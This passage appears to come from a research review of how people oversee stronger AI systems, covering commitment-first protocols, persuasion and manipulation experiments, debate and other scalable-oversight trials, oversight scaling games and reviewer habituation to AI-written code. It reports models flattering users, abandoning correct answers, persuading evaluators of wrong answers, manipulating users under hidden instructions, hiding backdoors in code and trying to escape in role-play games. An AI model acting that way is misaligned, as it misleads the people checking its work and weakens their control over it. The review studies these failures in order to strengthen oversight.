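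Most of the commitment-first experiments described earlier followed this rule incidentally, because the researchers had prepared the AI's advice in advance. The trainee teachers in Yan's study, for example, received misleading advice that could not adapt to what they had written, so the study's good results may not carry over to a live chatbot that receives the user's first answer. Everett and colleagues did not test the repair either. In their AI-first group, GPT-4 produced a more independent list when it received only the case, but no group of physicians answered first and then saw such a list.

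The wording of a question can also reveal the person's view to the model. Someone who asks "is this a tumour?" has already suggested an answer, so the question sent to the model should be neutral. The person is also likely to reveal their view once the discussion begins. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI said a patient had a fever, a physician objected, and the AI replied "You're absolutely correct". The physician had a point, since the temperature was just under the usual threshold. But a model may also back down when the user is wrong. Batista and Griffiths cite a study in which models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Keeping the model's original answer on the screen would at least make such a reversal visible.

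Secrecy has a drawback when the person has information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed that the skin looks yellow, which the model needs as input. The doctor can share this observation but withhold the diagnosis.

In many jobs the reviewer only checks something the model has already produced, such as a piece of software. The rule then applies to any second model that helps with the checking. A reviewer who asks it to list the problems in a program will get a more independent opinion than one who asks it to confirm that line 40 is wrong.

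### Models that argue for their answers

Hiding the person's answer does little against persuasion, because a model can argue well for its own answer without knowing what the person thinks. In ordinary use, doctors don't seem to give up correct answers often. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors working on difficult kidney cases had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their bigger problem was following the AI too little, since GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, after physicians consulted the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

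Nobody had told those models to win an argument, but training can make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human feedback made it better at convincing evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the task. The evaluators approved more wrong answers after the training. The study's models and its evaluators' methods are now dated, and newer models are much better at making a case.

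*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

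The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

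Of the people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. All of them had recorded an opinion before the conversation, much as in a commitment-first protocol, but many still changed it. It is unknown whether recording an opinion first made them change less, because there was no comparison group that skipped this step.

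The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

### Volume, speed and accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

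This restriction is the closest the persuasion experiments come to a forcing step, since it resembles a delayed reveal. But it changed both length and speed, so it doesn't show whether a delay alone would help. The restricted AI also remained about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by almost ten points. A company could easily limit a model to a short defence of its work, but a reviewer may need the missing detail to check the work.

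Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt that the other party had lied or made things up (0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The researchers didn't vary accuracy deliberately, so these findings are only correlational, and most participants had no quick way to check a claim. The findings still suggest that a reviewer who judges an explanation by how convincing it sounds will learn little about whether it is true.

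Persuasive skill doesn't require a large or especially capable model either. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The study's lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, reports that very small models can be trained to be as persuasive as the largest ones. An overseer might therefore encounter a model that is much better at persuading people than at the task it was given.

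In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about oversight, where an approval takes effect as soon as the reviewer gives it.

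### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that covertly tries to persuade people during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant and had people use it for four weeks before randomly assigning 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

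The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also translated the results into a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved 21% of the votes, compared with 1% for the hidden arguments, whose confidence interval includes zero.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But this explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier chats offered more openings received more arguments without being any more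 persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

### From politics to technical review

We can learn little about professional review from the low rate of exposure in the study by Velez and colleagues. A person who checks a model's work always reads what it has written, so every review gives the model a chance to persuade. If the model explains and defends each answer at length, the open conversation is the closer comparison. If it only adds a reassuring sentence to a long document, the hidden arguments may be closer.

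Political opinions also differ from technical judgements in what counts as a mistake. Someone who becomes more favourable to a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may have learned something, and the experiments didn't score either the earlier or the later opinion as correct. A reviewer who approves faulty software has made an error that a test might have exposed. Where such a test exists and is quick to run, it should make reviewers less easily swayed by the model's eloquence. The drawn routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly let people see for themselves that the AI was wrong.

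When no such test exists, the reviewer has to judge the argument on its merits, and the political results become more relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for people who knew more). Reviewers of a much stronger model often have similarly limited knowledge. But a professional may have more to lose from a wrong decision than a paid volunteer has from changing an opinion. The political experiments show that current models can out-argue experts in text, but they don't measure how many wrong technical answers a reviewer would approve as a result.

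### A watchdog for manipulative conversations

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning during the conversation could protect people from manipulation. Their tool, AI Watchdog, shows an animated dog beside the chat window while a separate language model classifies each exchange. When that model detects a manipulative tactic, the dog barks, names the tactic and asks the user a question about what they have just read.

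The 150 participants used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to use five tactics at set points: flattery, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user hadn't raised, and encouraging something harmful. After each tactic, the participant had to decide whether to follow the AI's suggestion.

The experiment had five groups of 30. One had no protection. Two received the dog's warnings as they chatted, and one of these had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. The other two read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to draft a manipulative message as practice.

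| | Followed the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 59.3% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In the clearest example, people chose between two hotels, and the AI praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings.

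The watchdog improved people's decisions but did not measurably improve their ability to spot manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the groups didn't differ significantly. Nor did they differ in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. The group that received warnings may have seen no point in flagging a message the watchdog had just warned them about.

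Requiring a written reply brought no detectable benefit. The groups were too small to show that it did harm, since the 9-point difference between the two kinds of warning has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 20. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have taken attention away from the message itself, but they didn't measure attention. False alarms may also have contributed. The published error rates imply that each person in the written-reply group had to answer 12 or 13 warnings in a 30-to-40-minute session, and that about three in ten came at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People could type anything to continue, so they could easily have stopped thinking about their replies.

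Following the AI was not always a mistake in this experiment. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but some of those suggestions may have been sensible. Sycophancy threatens a commitment-first protocol when the AI confirms a user's wrong answer, whereas here the AI praised the user's taste.

### Combining forcing with a persuasive or sycophantic model

Poonsiriwong and colleagues believe they were the first to test cognitive forcing against manipulation in an extended conversation with an AI. They did not test a commitment-first protocol, since no participants recorded a choice before the AI made its suggestion. Everett and colleagues varied who answered first, but they used only one model and discovered its sycophancy afterwards. Bo and colleagues varied the sycophancy but had all participants write down hypotheses. None of these experiments can therefore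 show how much answering first protects people against a model that argues or flatters.

An experiment could show this by giving reviewers technical work with known errors and independently varying whether they answer before seeing the model's output, whether the model receives their answer, and whether it only states its conclusion or also argues for it. The researchers would need to count right answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones separately from wrong answers that the model confirmed, because average accuracy would mix the two.

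## Experiments in which weaker people supervise stronger models

People who supervise a much stronger model will probably need help from other models, even though models can flatter and persuade. Researchers in scalable oversight try to design help that people can trust. To test a design, they need supervisors who know less than the model and a reliable answer key for checking the supervisors' judgments afterwards.

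*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted sandwiching, an approach Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to answer correctly with the model's help but without help from experts. Experts then grade the results, or the researchers grade them using an answer key that experts have approved.

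### How researchers create a capability gap

The simplest way to make a supervisor weaker than an adviser is to hide a text from the supervisor. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about short stories that only their advisers could read. The judges lacked information rather than skill, so reading the story would have closed the gap. They could understand any passage an adviser quoted, whereas someone who can't follow a proof gains little from seeing all of it.

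Other researchers recruit non-experts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked people about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. These participants lacked background knowledge as well as particular facts, which is closer to supervising a stronger model, although a web search could supply some of what they lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used non-experts, with a much stronger model (Claude Opus 4.5) and no hidden text.

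Researchers can also pick a task on which the model already beats the people who rate its work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did this at Google DeepMind with a fact-checking model. This gap is the most realistic because nobody has handicapped the raters. But the model was more accurate only on average and on one narrow task, and the raters still did better on some cases.

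All of these experiments depend on an answer key that people could write, so none tests how well people supervise a model that outperforms the best experts. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answer keys to become harder to collect as models improve.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer each one.

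| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than the model alone, which is the stricter test of oversight. There was no forcing step, so they could ask for the answer straight away, but some preferred to ask for specific facts first so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them.

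The figures come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five in each group for outperforming the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would rarely learn. Participants were still sometimes confidently wrong. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

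Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more messages with the model. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, as long as each can answer questions the other can't. But it requires no skill at spotting the model's errors, and its advantage will shrink as models can answer more of the questions. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't establish how people got their answers.

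In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this for AI in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Michael and colleagues tested the method with human advisers, many from a university debating team, as stand-ins for future AI.

The judge recorded a probability for each of two answers before hearing any arguments. In each round, each debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge then updated the probabilities and either stopped or accepted a small score penalty to continue. For comparison, other sessions used an arrangement called consultancy, in which a single adviser defended an answer chosen at random and was therefore wrong half the time.

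With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of single-adviser sessions (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 played the advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so a single dishonest adviser misled judges less often.

A forcing step might have prevented some of the judges' mistakes. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round, and in another 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations but didn't test this. In 38% of the wrong debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. However, in 46% the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, which a more careful judge would still have lacked. These categories overlap, and the percentages are based on only about 24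 debates.

Khan and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden text but used language models as debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But when judges had a single adviser, Recchia and colleagues report, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) tried critiques instead, using CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone. It therefore helped people pass the weaker test of oversight but not the stricter one.

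Comparing debate with a single adviser makes debate look better because the adviser is wrong half the time. Someone who always agrees with that adviser will score 50%, but someone who always agrees with a good model will score much higher. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which a protocol with human judges had done better than simply showing people a modern frontier model's own answer.

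### Debate about contested and unfamiliar claims

The judges in the story experiments began with almost no opinion, but in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade masks block particles less well than surgical masks.

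Judges recorded an answer and their confidence, then discussed the claim for three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The advisers had reference sources to cite. Judges then gave a final answer and a written reason.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The final scores differed significantly overall and among people with mainstream beliefs (71% versus 56%), but not among sceptics. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

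Writing down a right answer gave judges limited protection against being talked out of it. When a single adviser argued against a judge's right answer, the judge abandoned it in about half of the sessions (71 of 140). When the adviser argued against a wrong answer, the judge changed it in about three quarters (62 of 83), which suggests that judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

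Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as judges on little-known technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, read either a debate or a single adviser's case, and chose again. Debaters had three turns of at most 100 words each.

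Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and did not change significantly with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). But the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In a simple test, the two groups' final scores do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.25). The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

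Combining judges' verdicts helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the case afterwards added nothing. When people were at least 75% confident in an answer after a debate, they were right 74% of the time, so confidence could help decide which cases need another reviewer.

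### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues made their experiments more like everyday oversight by telling people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was right on three of them. Everyone recorded a probability before questioning the chatbot. Half also received arguments from the model for both possible answers before the conversation.

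People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% with the chatbot, below the chatbot's 75%. Those who received both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who received both arguments did better than the others when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. The instructions let them ignore the arguments, so this was a weaker intervention than making them see the opposing case.

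Seventy-two conversations ended with a right answer even though the chatbot had initially been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot simply argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together useful information, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that had consistent false beliefs or was good at deception.

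Their other experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for at least $17.50 a question. They estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, estimated again, researched online for about 20 minutes, and then made a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received a list from GPT-4 of questions to research.

This procedure required a lot of thought, but people's final answers were no more accurate than GPT-4's. The group with the research questions scored 73%, the other group 74% and GPT-4 75%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people may have taken support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. Evidence on the web may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

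Ten other people did the research without any AI and, as a group, also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Some people could therefore find the answers themselves, but the group was too small and varied to show that seeing the AI's answer does harm.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues got better results by giving people only the cases the AI was unsure about. Their AI searched the web, selected quotes and decided whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time.

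The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its valid answers to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on uncertain cases, with about 72 raters in each group. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The figure marked "about" comes from the published averages.

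| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Also the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when they were right but did a lot of harm when they were wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer will always defer to it. Search results and quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A debate between two versions of the AI's case brought no improvement (64.9%), perhaps because it gave raters too much to read.

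The combined system reached 91.3% when several raters used the quotes and voted on each sentence. People and AI together therefore passed the stricter test of oversight, although the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure success.

The method doesn't protect against confident errors. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences it was sure about. No person would see those 125 or so errors in the combined system. They are the most important cases for a model that is dangerous because it is confidently wrong or hides its uncertainty.

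The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotes no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters significantly less accurate. A bonus for accuracy didn't reduce the harm from wrong verdicts.

### More thought or better information

Most of these protocols contain something that resembles cognitive forcing, but the researchers usually gave it to everyone.

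| Study | Forcing element | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | None | Chatbot or no chatbot |
| Michael and colleagues | Everyone recorded a probability first | One adviser or a debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Everyone recorded an answer first and gave a reason at the end | One adviser or a debate |
| Carro and colleagues | Everyone recorded an answer first | Mainly one adviser or a debate |
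| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot experiment | Everyone recorded a probability first | With or without arguments for both answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, research experiment | Everyone recorded a probability first and did research | With or without suggested research questions |
| Jain and colleagues | Some raters didn't see the AI's verdict | Which parts of the AI's work raters saw |

None of these studies compared people who recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer with people who didn't, so they can't show whether committing first helps someone supervise a stronger model. They also can't isolate the effect of the written reason that Rahman and colleagues required.

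The first judgements that people recorded were often close to guesses. In 91% of the debates about stories, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. In the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, first estimates barely favoured the right answer on average. Comparing such estimates with the AI's answer would reveal very little, which fits the earlier calculation that a disagreement becomes less informative as the gap between the person and the model widens.

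Debate forced people to consider the opposing case, but it also gave them new information. The new information probably mattered most in the story experiment, because nobody can work out the plot of an unread story by thinking harder. Single advisers quoted slightly more of the text per round than debaters did, but debate had the advantage that an opponent could challenge a misleading quote or supply a missing one. Judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser in about half of the single-adviser sessions they got wrong.

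Extra thought could have had more effect in the COVID-19 experiment, because people already knew something about the subject. An opposing argument might have supplied facts they lacked or prompted them to use facts they knew. To separate these effects, researchers could give some judges an opposing argument and make others write their own. If writing one helped as much as reading one, extra thought would be the better explanation.

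Jain and colleagues came closest to varying a forcing element on its own. Some raters saw only search results and quotes, while others also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues liken the first condition, a partial explanation, to cognitive forcing. Raters in that condition did better when the AI was wrong, despite having less information, which suggests that leaving out the conclusion protected their judgement.

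But the AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of these 280 sentences, so it was poor information. Where the AI was more confident and more accurate, some fuller help worked better than evidence alone. Withholding the AI's conclusion, like other forcing designs, can therefore reduce accuracy where the AI is better than the person.

### How oversight might weaken as the gap grows

Trials with people usually test one gap at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled what happens as the gap widens by having language models of different abilities play games against each other. In each game an overseer tried to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They gave every model one score as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

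p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's score and E_H is the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then related these scores to each model's general ability, measured by its public ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

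| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate looks best, but a judge guessing between two sides would also be right about half the time.

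These figures already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one that then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose general ability translates point for point into skill at the game. If the task favours neither side, one stage across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages of 200 points succeed about 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, one stage succeeds 76% of the time and two stages succeed 83% of the time.

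The same formula gives a rough idea of what forcing could add. If a forcing step were worth 100 points, it would raise an evenly matched overseer's success rate from 50% to 64%, but would raise the rate of an overseer 400 points behind only from 9% to 15%. Nobody has measured what forcing is worth on this scale, and its value might change with the gap between overseer and model.

The model's assumptions are strong. Chatbot Arena partly measures what users like. The backdoor estimate seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the results, because even the strongest opponents barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. In debate, the judges improved as their general ability rose while the debaters didn't, and Engels and colleagues consider this promising. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so stronger judges may simply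 have known more of the answers.

The overseers in these games were also AI models, and people may respond differently. When Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges without giving them prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The games also don't include fatigue, boredom or habituation, which might worsen a human overseer's results.

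### Work that a computer can check

A gap in ability between supervisor and model matters much less when a computer can verify the answer. Suppose an AI proposes a faster method for solving 3-SAT, a logic problem, and writes a proof in Lean that the method works. Lean is a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. A reader doesn't need to be as good at mathematics as the AI to trust that proof, and a persuasive explanation can't make the checker accept a faulty step.

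The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, it must define 3-SAT correctly, count all of an algorithm's steps, cover the hardest cases as well as typical ones, and avoid assumptions that make the result trivial. Otherwise, the proof could be valid but prove the wrong claim. Reading formal definitions takes expertise, but far less work than following a long, unfamiliar proof.

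Commitment-first is better suited to checking a theorem's formal statement than to judging its proof, because someone who can't produce the proof may still know what they want proved. Before reading the model's formal statement, they could write in ordinary language what the theorem should say, including its conditions and exceptions, and then compare the two. None of the trials above tested this.

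Ordinary software is harder to check because most programs come with tests rather than proofs. In the backdoor game, the altered program had to pass all the original tests and still give a wrong output on an input the opponent had chosen. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties someone has specified.

Software can check parts of a policy memo or a research plan, even though nobody can write a formal statement that captures everything the reader wants from one. Michael and colleagues used software to confirm that debaters' quotes came from the story, and Jain and colleagues used it to confirm quotes from web pages. The judges and raters didn't have to check whether the quotes were real, but they still had to decide whether the source was trustworthy and whether the passage supported the claim.

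## Observation of people who review AI work for months

Researchers have begun to record how people review AI work in their everyday jobs. These studies show the conditions under which a forcing step would have to work, though they don't test cognitive forcing itself. Most of them concern software, where AI agents write code and run commands for hours and ask a person to approve their actions.

### Approval of code written by AI agents

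The most detailed record comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To change a project there, a programmer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that another person usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. AI agents now submit them too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

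Yu and colleagues compared the early half of each person's reviews with the late half. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of early reviews and 36.8% of late ones. The researchers also sorted the reviews into deciles by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled.

| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
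| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 points from the first decile to the last, more than twice the rise between the halves. Both figures come from the same reviews, but the first compares only the two extremes, while the halves include everything in the middle. The first five deciles average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, which nearly matches the comparison of halves. The smaller figure describes the typical change better. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so a tenth of their record is only one or two reviews, and the pooled figures give more weight to people who reviewed a lot.

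About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. Even in the last decile, about half of the reviews contained only comments, with neither an approval nor a request for changes.

Reviewers became more lenient only towards agent code. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human code more often than agent code (37.8% against 30.7%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent code. This comparison is looser than the main one because it follows monthly averages. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to compare the same individuals.

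### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good and trusted it accordingly. They may have had too much to review and approved code to clear the backlog. Or they may have become habituated, meaning their response weakened with repetition and they stopped looking closely.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, combined with a growing workload, best explains the rise in approval rates. Their main evidence is that inline comments, the remarks reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). If reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, the researchers argue, they would have approved more code but inspected it as thoroughly as before.

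But the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how hard the reviewer looks for them. Someone who reads every line of a flawless pull request may have nothing to write. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if their attention never slipped, and those whose approvals rose most would also be those whose comments fell most. Some drop in effort would also be sensible, since checking is less useful when errors are rarer.

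The evidence on workload is also hard to interpret. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Most of that time is probably waiting, and the data do not show how long anyone spent reading. Reviews that took longer to arrive were not clearly more likely to be approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may have grown only because agents began submitting work at different times of day.

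The researchers tried to rule out better code as the explanation for the rise in approval. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, though a change of the same length can be much easier to get right. People who reviewed several agents' work became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. That makes it unlikely that one improved product caused the whole trend, but all the agents received updates during 2025.

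Yu and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each reviewer and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But a reviewer's experience increases with the date, and a record of 17 reviews contains little information for telling the two apart.

Approval of agent code could also rise because experienced users get better code from the agent, even if reviewers stay careful. People who work with an agent for months may learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them. If they gave the agent the routine tasks and left the difficult ones to human programmers, approval would rise for agent code and fall for human code, as both did in this study. The study has no data on who assigned the tasks or how hard they were.

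The dataset has no measure of code quality, so it cannot show whether the reviewers' growing trust was justified. It was justified if the pull requests they approved caused fewer and fewer faults once merged. If the fault rate stayed level or rose while reviewers approved more, they had probably become careless or overloaded. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams rotate reviewers, audit long runs of approvals and show reviewers the trend in their own approvals alongside later defects, but they tested none of these measures.

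### Fewer comments, written much as before

Two of the same researchers returned to the data in September 2026. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, expected habituated reviewers to write vaguer and more repetitive comments, and hoped this would give a warning before approvals began to rise. They analysed 10,104 inline comments for variety of vocabulary, amount of information, references to specific code, and whether the comment made a request or asked a question. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last.

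Together with the earlier result, this suggests that reviewers commented less often but in much the same way, which is some evidence against a general decline in care. However, a reviewer who approves a pull request without reading it usually leaves no comment, so an analysis of language excludes the reviews most likely to show habituation.

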